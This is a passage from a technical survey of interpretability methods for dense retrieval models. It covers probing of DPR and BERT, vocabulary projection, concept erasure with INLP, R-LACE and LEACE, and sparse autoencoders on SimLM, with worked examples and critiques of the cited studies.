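| 5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Plain BERT did at least as well as DPR, though their best layers were nearly tied. Reichman and Heck conclude that BERT can already tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones and that DPR's training mainly changes how the network accesses this knowledge.

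The same paper also shows that a model can do well on the probe and still rank passages poorly. Reichman and Heck had DPR and plain BERT search 21 million Wikipedia passages. For "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", DPR returned passages from the articles on Saruman, Sauron, Morgoth and Legolas, while plain BERT returned articles such as "Millennium Earl" and "The Enchanted Apples of Oz". The two models do equally well on the probe, but only DPR arranges its vectors so that related texts have high dot products.

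How much the accuracies say about relevance depends on the probe's design. The only control was a probe with random weights, which performed at chance, as it must. It does not reveal what a trained probe could have extracted from an untrained network. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, repeated the experiment and found that the original paper had not described the probe's structure. They joined the query vector *q* and the passage vectors *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on into one long vector and applied a single linear layer, so that the score for choosing passage *i* is

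$$u_i=a_i\cdot q+\sum_j c_{ij}\cdot p_j+b_i$$

with trained weights *a*, *c* and *b*. The query and the passages contribute separate terms and are never multiplied with each other, as they are in a dot product. Such a probe cannot reward a passage for matching the query. It can only learn what relevant passages look like in general, for instance if passages that contain answers tend to come from the openings of articles. Its accuracy may therefore have little to do with relevance to a particular question. Training the same probe without the query vector would settle this. If the original probe had the same form, its 84 percent has the same problem.

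With this caveat, Yao and colleagues found the same pattern for DPR on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Their accuracies were 10 to 15 percent lower than the original ones, and the passage encoder often did worse than the question encoder. Contriever also scored close to plain BERT. But RepLlama, a retriever built on the text-generating model Llama 2, had much higher probe accuracy than plain Llama from about the twelfth layer on, with a gain of 18 to 22 percent in the deeper layers. The claim that training a retriever adds nothing a probe can detect therefore holds at most for the BERT-based models.

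Reichman and Heck supported their claim with a second experiment that also relies on the probe. They used three editing methods to overwrite facts in BERT and counted a fact as removed if the probe could no longer pick the right passage. After DPR training, between 81 and 100 percent of the removed facts were still missing, depending on the method. They infer that a retriever can only find facts already stored in its starting network. But if the probe responds to the general look of a passage, its failure after an edit may reflect damage to the vectors instead of the loss of one fact.

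### Cross-encoders and current retrievers

In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024) probed four large language models, with 6.9 to 13 billion parameters, that read the query and passage together. These models are cross-encoders, so the results do not carry over directly to dense retrievers. The researchers retrieved 100 passages for each of 500 MS MARCO queries, averaged each model's activations over all tokens, and trained a linear probe for each of 19 classical ranking features.

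Probes read the number and share of query words that occur in the passage with an R² of 0.95 to 0.98. The mean term frequency (TF) divided by passage length and the variance of TF times IDF also passed 0.85 in the model that Chowdhury and colleagues studied most closely. The BM25 score, passage length, and the sum and maximum of TF were hard or impossible to read. Several features had a negative R², which only means that the probe failed on new data, though Chowdhury and colleagues interpret it as a negative correlation.

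The most readable features depend on the query, so a dense retriever's passage vector cannot contain them. Chowdhury and colleagues also estimated how much the neurons their probes identified contributed to the ranking. These neurons ranked within the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 84 for the larger one. This links the readable features to the output, although the same neurons may also carry other information.

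*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) probes for relevance itself, again in models that read the query and passage together. Linear probes recovered the relevance labels mostly after the early layers, which fits the idea that the model must first combine the two texts.

Researchers still use probes on current dense retrievers. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) trains linear classifiers on the layers of several recent models but leaves out OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, because the company's API returns only the final vector. For commercial retrievers, outsiders can therefore probe what information the vector contains but not where in the network that information arises.

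### Turning a vector into a list of words

A probe answers only the question that its labels pose. Vocabulary projection needs no labels and no training. It uses a part of BERT that retrievers normally discard. During pre-training, BERT had to guess hidden words, and its word-prediction layer turned the vector at a hidden position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot g(h))}{\sum_j\exp(v_j\cdot g(h))}$$

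Here *vᵢ* is BERT's input vector for token *i*, and *g* is a small trained transformation. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, fed DPR's final query and passage vectors into this layer and sorted the vocabulary by probability. DPR's training never involved the word-prediction layer, so the output might not have made sense.

It usually did. For the question "where do the great lakes meet the ocean", the list begins with "lakes", "lake", "shore", "ocean", "confluence" and "river". For a question about the record label associated with southern soul, the fifth word is "motown", the correct answer, which does not appear in the question.

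Ram and colleagues then took the words that a question from Natural Questions shares with its relevant passage, excluding stop words such as "the", and measured how many appear in the lists. In DPR, 63 percent of these shared words were among the top 20 for the question and 53 percent among the top 20 for the passage. For BERT before DPR's training, the figures were 16 and 8 percent. The words that BM25 would match are therefore prominent in DPR's vectors, even though DPR never compares words directly.

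The passage lists also favour some of the passage's words over others. Ram and colleagues averaged the reciprocal rank of different groups of words in these lists, on a scale where 100 would mean that every word came first. The average was 3.0 for passage words in general and 26.1 for those that also occurred in the question. In plain BERT the values were 0.5 and 1.4, so training increased the ratio from about 3 to almost 9. Ram and colleagues describe this as the passage encoder predicting which words a question will use. The results fit equally well with a more modest interpretation, that the vector emphasizes the passage's main subject and people ask about main subjects.

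Almost 14 percent of the top five tokens in the question lists were absent from the question but present in the relevant passage. This resembles query expansion, an older technique in which a search engine adds related terms to a query so that it can match texts that use different words. It suggests how a dense retriever could match texts that share few words, though Ram and colleagues only conjecture that DPR uses these tokens in ranking.

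### Missing words and an attempt to restore them

Sometimes an important word ranks low in a passage's list. For the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", DPR failed to retrieve the right passage, and "michael" ranked low in that passage's list even though it appears in the title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. To test whether it is associated with retrieval failures, they took questions for which BM25 had found a correct passage in its top five, so that the question and passage would share important words. The lowest-ranked shared word typically ranked much lower in passages that DPR failed to retrieve than in those it found. This is a correlation, and an unusual name could cause both the low rank and the retrieval failure.

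They then tried to put the words back. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, they searched for a vector *sₜ* from which the word-prediction layer would output that token almost with certainty. They averaged the vectors for all tokens in a text, weighted by IDF, and added the result to the text's original vector:

$$e'_x=e_x+\lambda\,\frac{\ell_x}{\lVert\ell_x\rVert},\qquad \ell_x=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IDF}(x_i)\,s_{x_i}$$

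The constant λ controls how much the added words count. Ram and colleagues changed both query and passage vectors this way, without training the retriever further. They tested DPR and two other dense retrievers of the same size, S-MPNet and Spider. One of the test sets, EntityQuestions, consists of simple questions about people, places and other entities.

| Model | BEIR, nDCG@10 | With added words | EntityQuestions, answer in top 20 | With added words |
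|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 21.4 | 26.4 | 49.7% | 65.4% |
| S-MPNet | 43.1 | 44.1 | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| Spider | 27.4 | 29.5 | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| BM25 | 42.9 | – | 71.4% | – |

On Natural Questions, which DPR was trained on, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 results rose only from 78.1 to 79.4 percent, and the share with an answer in first place fell slightly.

These gains make it likely that the retrievers lack useful word information on unfamiliar subjects. They are weaker evidence that the missing words in the lists caused the failures. Writing *l* for the added part scaled to length one, the new score is

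$$e'_q\cdot e'_p=e_q\cdot e_p+\lambda\,(e_q\cdot l_p+l_q\cdot e_p)+\lambda^2\,l_q\cdot l_p$$

The last term compares only the added words of the two texts, so it adds a soft form of word matching to the original score. It would favour passages that share rare words with the query even if the original vectors had omitted nothing.

The ablations also support this. On the development questions of EntityQuestions, the method raised DPR from 50.4 to 65.2 percent. When Ram and colleagues replaced the specially fitted vectors with BERT's ordinary input vectors, DPR still reached 61.8 percent. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on the directions that the word-prediction layer reads. Leaving out the IDF weights had a larger effect, lowering DPR to 57.7 percent. So weighting by rarity still helped DPR, even though a probe can easily read rarity from BERT's token vectors. A more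 direct test of token amnesia would add only the missing word to one passage and compare the effect with that of adding a word already at the top of the passage's list.

### Why the word-prediction layer still works

DPR starts from BERT's weights, and contrastive training only optimizes it to score relevant pairs higher than others. If BERT's existing directions for words already help with this, replacing them would do little to reduce the training loss.

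Evidence from retrievers built on text-generating models supports this. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (Nie, Zhang and Wu, 2024) applied vocabulary projection to eight embedding models based on GPT-Neo, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral. In one example, a sentence about a Game Boy Advance video game, most of the top words before adaptation were ones like "and" and "the". Afterwards they included "game", "November" and "Nintendo", although the sentence does not mention Nintendo. Nie and colleagues found that adaptation had changed the vectors mainly along one direction, the first principal component, and that adjusting this component by hand brought the content words to the top.

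Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found a similar problem in language models not trained for retrieval. In both studies, the vectors encoded the content words, but a component common to all texts hid them. In these language models, that component points toward frequent, uninformative words. Filtering out the directions responsible improved results on a broad benchmark of embedding tasks by up to 14.1 percent.

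The lists are therefore an unreliable explanation of the ranking. Suppose each passage vector is the sum of a shared part *c* and a part specific to the passage. For a given query, *c* adds the same amount to every passage's dot product, so it cannot affect their order. But removing *c* can change the top of a list from "and" and "the" to "game" and "November". Two retrievers that score by dot product could therefore produce identical rankings and completely different word lists. With cosine scores, *c* can affect the order because it changes the length by which each passage vector is divided.

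The lists do retain much of what a search needs. Nie and colleagues built a retriever that represents each passage only by the top words of its list, and it kept about 80 percent of the original model's performance. But this test replaces the original scoring, so it measures what the lists contain and leaves open how the dense retriever itself arrives at its ranking. (*Latent Terms*, discussed here only for comparison, finds searchable vocabularies in dense retrievers by training sparse autoencoders instead.)

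### What a word's absence proves

The method assumes that the vector and the vocabulary share the same space. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption as the method's main limitation. The assumption is riskier for earlier layers and for retrievers whose training moved them further from the starting model. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes a variant called the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before the word-prediction layer. This can make the lists easier to read, but, as with probes, it is unclear how much of the output comes from the trained component.

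Even when the spaces match, a low rank is weak evidence that the vector lacks a word. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that in language models, information that later computation relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens. BERT computes the scores of 30,522 tokens from 768 numbers, so it cannot set each score independently, and a word's rank depends partly on which other words have similar vectors. The tokenizer also splits rare names into pieces that mean little in a list, such as "re" and "##ba" for "Reba". Other properties, such as "this passage is long" or "this word occurs twice", have no entry in the vocabulary.

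So when "michael" ranks low, the vector may have lost the name or may store it in a direction that the word-prediction layer does not use. A probe trained to distinguish passages containing "michael" from similar ones without it could help tell these cases apart. If the probe succeeded, the failed search would have to come from a mismatch between the query vector and how the passage vector stores the name.

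Researchers can also apply vocabulary projection to the output of a single attention head to see which words it promotes. Head 0.9 of TAS-B, for example, responds to repeated words. If the repeated word ranked first in the projection, that would suggest the head writes the word's identity into the residual stream. An unrecognizable list of words would be harder to interpret because the head is so early in the network. Either way, the list, like a probe's accuracy, would show what information is available but not whether the ranking uses it.

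## Removing a property from the model and measuring the loss in ranking

Property removal, also called causal probing, extends probing by testing whether the ranking uses a property that a probe can detect. The researcher deletes from the vectors whatever lets a linear probe detect the property, ranks the passages with the altered vectors, and compares nDCG@10 before and after. If the ranking gets worse, the retriever was probably using the property or something closely tied to it. Like probing, the method works on ordinary text, so researchers can apply it to properties such as the type of a question.

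### Deleting one direction

For a property that is a number, the deletion has an exact formula, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, derive. Let *X* be a table with one row per text, holding that text's vector, and let *y* list the property's value for each text. Subtract the average from both, so that they are centred on zero. The projection is then

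$$P=I-\frac{X^\top y\,y^\top X}{y^\top X X^\top y}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Apart from a scaling factor, *X*ᵀ*y* is the covariance between the vectors and the property, so it points in the direction in which the vectors shift as the property increases. Multiplying a vector by *P* deletes its component along that direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it.

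Suppose three passages contain "snowfall" three times, twice and once, and their centred vectors have only two entries. The centred counts are 1, 0 and −1, so *X*ᵀ*y* = 1·(2, 1) + 0·(−1, 1) − 1·(−1, −2) = (3, 3). The projection removes the diagonal direction:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{1}{18}\begin{pmatrix}9&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

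| Passage | Count of "snowfall" | Vector | After removal | Score for query (1, 0) | Score for query (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| B | 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 → −1 | −2 → −2 |
| C | 1 | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | −1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |

Before the removal, a linear probe with weights (1/3, 1/3) predicts the counts perfectly. Afterwards, A and C have the same vector although their counts differ most, and no linear probe can do better than always guessing the average. The ranking test adds a check on whether the ranking for a given query depends on the deleted direction. For the query (1, 0), it does, because A loses its lead over C. For the query (1, −1), nothing changes, so the ranking did not depend on that direction even though the passage vectors contained the count.

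In the example, the method still leaves B with a different vector from A and C, so a non-linear probe could tell "twice" from "once or three times". Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the covariance is zero. The guarantee does not extend to non-linear predictors, and the rest of a transformer is non-linear.

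### Properties that are classes

Question type is a class, not a number, and the formula above doesn't solve that case. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the removal as a game between a linear classifier with weights θ, which tries to predict the class, and a projection *P*, which tries to prevent it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P_k}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, *g*⁻¹ turns the classifier's output into a probability, and 𝒫ₖ is the set of projections that delete *k* directions. This set is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The practical method, R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure), therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages. It alternates between improving the classifier and improving *P*, then rounds *P* to a true projection. The researcher chooses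 *k*, ideally the smallest number of directions whose removal stops the classifier from predicting the property.

R-LACE replaced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. The best classifier's weights generally don't point along the covariance, so one round leaves some of the property behind, and repeated rounds can delete far more directions than necessary. In 2021, Elazar and others used INLP for amnesic probing, an approach that most later studies of this kind follow. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT and measured how much worse it became at guessing hidden words.

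The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT-base. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions but left the property partly readable, and it did the most damage at layer 6. Their method, LEACE, deleted 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Differences in effect between layers may therefore partly reflect how much other information the removal destroyed.

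### Six properties of TCT-ColBERT

Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, applied property removal to the 12-layer retriever TCT-ColBERT. They tested six properties:

- the BM25 score of a query and passage;
- term importance, a classical weight that is high for words more common in relevant passages than in others;
- semantic similarity, with scores from a separate sentence-embedding model as labels;
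- named entities, such as people and places, which a standard language-processing tool marked in the passages;
- coreference, which concerns whether two expressions in a passage refer to the same thing;
- question type, with six classes: abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and number.

The data for question type were an existing set of 5,453 labelled questions, and the data for most of the other properties were about 60,000 query–passage pairs from MS MARCO.

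A dual encoder has no internal vector that covers both texts, so Wallat and colleagues built one. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors of the query and the passage separately, then averaged the two results. They trained a linear and a non-linear probe on this combined vector and repeated every run five times. To compute the projection, they instead used the vectors of individual words or spans for entities, and only the query for question type.

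Wallat and colleagues checked whether the removal reduced the linear probe to the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and whether deleting a random subspace of the same size left the probe nearly unaffected. Deleting one direction per property removed all linear information about BM25, term importance, semantic similarity and coreference. Question type took four directions. Entity information was so spread out that deleting nearly all of it would have badly damaged the vectors, so they deleted eight directions and accepted an incomplete removal.

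They then deleted each property at one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured nDCG. The test set had 43 TREC queries, according to Heyjuke58's *Causal Probing*, the repository with the study's code.

| Property | Directions deleted | Layers where probes read it best | Layers where removal hurt ranking most |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 score | 1 | 9 | 9 and 10 |
| Term importance | 1 | 7 to 9 | 9 and 10 |
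| Question type | 4 | around 10 | around 10 and 11 |
| Named entities | 8 | little difference between layers | almost all |
| Semantic similarity | 1 | 8 | no substantial effect |
| Coreference | 1 | 4 and 5 | no substantial effect |

Probes could read all six properties, but only four affected the ranking when removed, which justifies the extra step of removing them. Semantic similarity is the clearest case, since a probing study would have listed it among the retriever's abilities even though removing it did not affect the ranking. At the last layer, removing most properties had only a small effect, although probes could still read them there.

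Wallat and colleagues also compared the probing results with their earlier study of cross-encoders, where the same kinds of information peaked in earlier layers. They suggest that a dual encoder has to preserve the information for longer because the query and passage interact only after layer 12.

Wallat and colleagues show that deleting random subspaces does little harm to the probes, but they compare the ranking only with that of the unaltered model. An nDCG curve for random subspaces would matter most for entities, where they deleted eight directions and saw an effect at almost every layer. With only 43 queries, small differences between layers are also uncertain.

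### Why semantic similarity appeared not to matter

Wallat and colleagues infer from these results that the model seems to rely more on word matching than on semantic matching. That would be surprising for a dense retriever, and the probe's design is a simpler explanation for the results.

Suppose two queries and two passages concern either snowfall, with the vector (1, 0), or college admissions, with the vector (0, 1). The dot product is 1 for pairs on the same subject and 0 for the others, so this tiny retriever matches by meaning perfectly. Now average each query with each passage, as the probe's input requires:

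| Query | Passage | Similarity | Average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| snowfall | snowfall | 1 | (1, 0) |
| admissions | admissions | 1 | (0, 1) |
| snowfall | admissions | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| admissions | snowfall | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

A linear probe's average output for the two matching pairs equals its output for the mismatched ones, whatever its weights. The covariance between the average vector and the similarity is zero, so the formula gives no direction to delete. A non-linear probe could succeed because the matching pairs have longer average vectors.

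Like the relevance probes for DPR, a linear probe on the average of the query and passage vectors can't detect whether the two fit together. Wallat and colleagues' linear probe did predict semantic similarity to some extent, but it could only have learned which queries and which passages tend to have high similarity scores. Removing that tendency from the model leaves nearly all of the matching intact, so the null result would be expected even from a retriever that ranks by meaning alone.

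The positive result for BM25 needs the same correction. BM25 also depends on what the two texts share, and a linear probe on the average of their vectors cannot check for shared words. The probe can still predict the score partly from each text alone, for instance because queries with many rare words tend to receive higher scores. The direction that mattered in layers 9 and 10 may therefore encode something like the rarity of a text's words, which would fit with the similar result for term importance. The BM25 result is therefore not evidence that the retriever computes word overlap. A probe on the entry-by-entry product of the query and passage vectors would be a better test, at least at the last layer, where the entries of that product add up to the retriever's score.

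Removing one direction also takes very little out of a 768-dimensional comparison. The formula guarantees that a linear probe can no longer predict the similarity score that another model assigned, but the retriever's own similarity score depends on all the directions in which its query and passage vectors vary.

### The last layer and the layers before it

Wallat and colleagues suggest that the retriever uses the linear information somewhere in the upper layers and then transforms or combines it, so that removing it at the end has little effect. Some of this pattern follows from simple algebra. At layer 12, only averaging and the dot product remain. If *u* is the deleted direction, scaled to length one, the new score is

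$$s'(q,p)=\hat q\cdot\hat p-(\hat q\cdot u)(\hat p\cdot u)$$

The removal subtracts a single product from the score, so it can change the order of the passages only if the query has a sizeable component along *u* and the passages differ along it. At layer 10, by contrast, the altered token vectors pass through two more layers of attention and feed-forward networks, which can amplify the change. A larger effect there may mean that those layers use the property, or only that unusual input disrupts them. Removing random directions at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

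Small effects in the early layers are ambiguous for the opposite reason. Probes recover term importance best at layers 7 to 9, so the network is probably still computing it at layer 3. Removing it there doesn't remove the words themselves, and later layers can compute it again from what remains. The projection for BM25 and semantic similarity guarantees only that the property can't be recovered linearly from the averaged vector, but the attention heads in the next layer use the individual token vectors. Wallat and colleagues also found that small non-linear probes recovered term importance almost as well after the removal as before, so a transformer layer may be able to recover it too.

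To counter recovery, Belrose and colleagues use a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit a removal to the first layer, apply it, run the altered vectors through the next layer, fit another removal there, and so on through the last layer. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing part of speech from every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older removal method raised the loss to 3.24, and they attribute the larger increase to damage to other information. Scrubbing TCT-ColBERT would show whether the weak effects in its lower layers come from recovery.

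### How reliable a removal is

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested removal methods on a task where they could check the result. BERT had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door", where the verb depends on the number of the subject, not the number of the nearer noun. They altered the vector at the verb's position, then used separately trained probes to measure completeness and selectivity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness is how fully the intervention had the intended effect on the target property, and selectivity is how well the other property survived.

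In the last layer, R-LACE had a completeness of 0.30 and a selectivity of 0.78, and INLP scored about the same. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector to the opposite value instead of deleting the property. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Interventions with higher combined scores on the two measures generally also impaired BERT's choice of verb more.

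The low completeness doesn't contradict the proof that linear removal is total. Under that proof, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess on the altered vectors. Completeness instead depends on whether Canby and colleagues' probes, which were trained only on unaltered vectors, give every answer the same probability after a removal. They often didn't, perhaps because a vector with no grammatical number corresponds to no real sentence. The later layers of a retriever are also trained only on unaltered vectors, so they may process a neutralised vector as if it had some value of the property.

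A null result after removal is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a property. The alternative for a retriever would be to shift the query vector for "who founded Rome" from the class of questions about people to the class about places, and see whether passages about places rank higher. Canby and colleagues also found that linear interventions worked better in BERT's later layers than in its earlier ones. TCT-ColBERT has the same architecture, so this difference could be part of the reason the effects were concentrated in layers 9 to 11.

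### Later work on text embeddings

Removing a property from the last layer can make ranking worse. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of Contriever from different random starting points and used INLP to remove gender from the final query and passage vectors. They then tested the models on questions about people and other entities. nDCG@10 fell by about 5 points on questions that specified a gender, such as "who is the first foreign born first lady?", and did not change on those that didn't.

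The neutral questions serve as a control, because general damage to the vectors would have lowered scores on both the neutral and the gendered questions. The comparison also suggests another reason why the effects in TCT-ColBERT were weak. If only a few of the 43 queries depend on a property, removing it will barely change the average score. In the 2024 experiment, how easily a probe could detect gender correlated strongly with performance on the gendered questions, but not with performance on Natural Questions or MS MARCO as a whole.

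Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found that the retrievers performed differently on questions about women and questions about men, even after gender information was removed from the vectors. That information helped the retrievers answer the questions but didn't cause the gap, which the researchers attribute to the questions or the passage collection.

Removing a property can also improve a ranking. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove a text's language or source from the vectors of ten embedding models. In one test, the model had to find the German or Italian summary of the same Swiss court case. For the large multilingual version of E5, the share of cases with the right summary in first place rose from 0.18 to 0.83. The model had evidently been getting worse results by using the text's language to judge similarity. Looking only for a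 drop in nDCG can therefore miss properties that a model uses. Average nDCG can also stay the same when many rankings have changed, if removing a property helps some queries and hurts others.

The gains were larger where the vectors' main direction of variation accounted for more of the total variance (a correlation of 0.79). In these collections, that direction tends to separate languages or sources. This fits the formula for the last layer, in which deleting a direction matters only if the texts differ along it. Removals fitted on one collection did not lower average nDCG@10 on unrelated legal and news searches. But Fan and colleagues mostly compared documents with documents. They note that an earlier study had mixed results when it removed language in multilingual retrieval, and they suggest that short queries may benefit less.

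Properties correlated with the task are harder to delete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image embeddings, including those of chest X-rays in which the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. The paper proves that when a property and a task label are associated, no representation can hide the property from linear probes both overall and within each class of the task while still carrying linear information about the task. Deleting the property overall therefore either destroys that task information or leaves the property readable within a class, for example among patients with the same diagnosis. In experiments with four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the property remained readable within classes in all four models.

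The proof covers binary properties and binary tasks, but the problem is relevant to BM25 and term importance because relevant passages tend to score higher on both. The covariance with BM25 therefore also reflects other differences between relevant and irrelevant passages, such as whether a passage reads like an answer. Deleting the direction it defines could lower nDCG even if the retriever did not use word matching. He et al. address this by computing the deletion within each class of the task, which on the X-rays recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. For a retriever, this would mean deleting only the BM25 differences among passages with the same relevance grade. If the ranking still got worse, relevance alone could not explain the drop.

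## Splitting passage vectors into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from the retriever's vectors alone and rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Probing and property removal require the researcher to choose a property first, and vocabulary projection can only describe a vector in BERT's tokens. An SAE has neither restriction, but the researcher has to work out what each direction stands for after it has been learned.

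### More concepts than dimensions

The simplest way to interpret a passage vector would be to read it one coordinate at a time. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tested this on SimLM. For a given coordinate, they took the nine MS MARCO passages with the highest values, added a random "intruder" passage, and asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to find the intruder. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 46 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they used their SAE's features instead of coordinates, it succeeded 86 percent of the time.

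Coordinates do badly partly because a concept can lie along any direction. Rotating all query and passage vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, so the scoring does not favor the coordinate directions. Another possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in small networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but more than two when each was rarely active.

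Suppose five directions lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading along the second direction gives 0.31 even though the second feature is absent. The network can discard such small readings with a threshold. But if the first and third features are both active, the reading along the second is 0.62, and a threshold that removed the smaller reading may be too low to remove this one. Superposition therefore causes little interference only when few features are active at once.

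Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features without it. A dense retriever's output calls for further caution because, without the threshold, Elhage and colleagues' networks stored no more features than they had dimensions. A retriever's output goes straight into a dot product, which has no threshold, so any overlap between directions affects the score. Some of that overlap may be useful. If the directions for "snowfall" and "winter" point partly the same way, a query about one will match passages about the other.

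### Training the autoencoder

Let *h* be a vector from the retriever. The SAE computes

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \tilde h=\sum_i z_i d_i+b$$

The encoder produces one number for every entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers, which are the feature activations *zᵢ*, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's direction *dᵢ*, then sums the results and adds a constant vector *b*. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and *b* to minimize the reconstruction loss ‖*h* − *h̃*‖², while the retriever stays frozen.

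Earlier SAEs enforced sparsity with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that this penalty shrinks all activations toward zero, including the ones that matter. TopK avoids the problem and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. In large dictionaries, many features may die, meaning they stop activating, and Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90 percent of features without countermeasures. Their remedy includes a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

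A fixed *k* forces a two-word query to use as many features as a dense paragraph. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping an average of *k* features per text. Suppose *k* = 2 and a batch holds two texts, the first with candidate activations of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the second with 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The four largest values in the batch are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first text keeps three features and the second keeps one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so a text's features no longer depend on which other texts are processed with it.

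Park and colleagues used BatchTopK. They encoded all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and about half a million training queries with SimLM. They then trained SAEs with 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the vectors, using average *k* values of 32, 48, 64 and 128. Each SAE took just under six hours to train on a single graphics card, so the method takes little compute once the vectors exist.

### From a feature to a label

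Each trained feature has a direction and an index in the dictionary, but no label. To label a feature, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activated it most, along with the activations, and asked the model to summarize the common pattern in one to eight words. For example, one feature active on a passage about prices and wages in the 1960s is labeled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

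Labels made this way are often too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all its strongest examples and scores well on a measure that hardly penalizes false alarms. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better labels when the labelling model sees texts from the whole range of activations instead of only those that activate the feature most. A common check, called detection, gives a second language model only the label and asks which texts will activate the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that this measures the quality of the feature and the label together, and recommends the intruder test because it needs no labels.

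Many of the SimLM labels seem to describe a word instead of a concept, such as "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", "Polysemous term 'host' across diverse domains" and "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards". We would expect this if SimLM's vectors preserve much of the passage's wording, which its pre-training encourages.

The dictionary's size could also be responsible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two much larger current embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the Transformers films and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. In the largest dictionary, separate features covered the films, the electrical devices and other parts of this mixture. *Aligning Sentence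 Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reported a similar feature in E5 that responds to Ajax the football club, the warship and the Greek hero. Shin and Kim's labelling model could mark a feature as unlabelable if its texts had no clear common thread, whereas Park and colleagues' instructions always required a description.

The features depend partly on the dictionary's size and training data. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, about 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched. Directions without a match may still be useful, but it is harder to argue that they are units the retriever itself uses.

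### How much of SimLM's ranking survives

To measure what an SAE loses, Park and colleagues replaced SimLM's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the searches again. The error in the table is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average vector. Spearman's correlation compares the order of the original and new ranked lists. A value of 1 means the order is the same.

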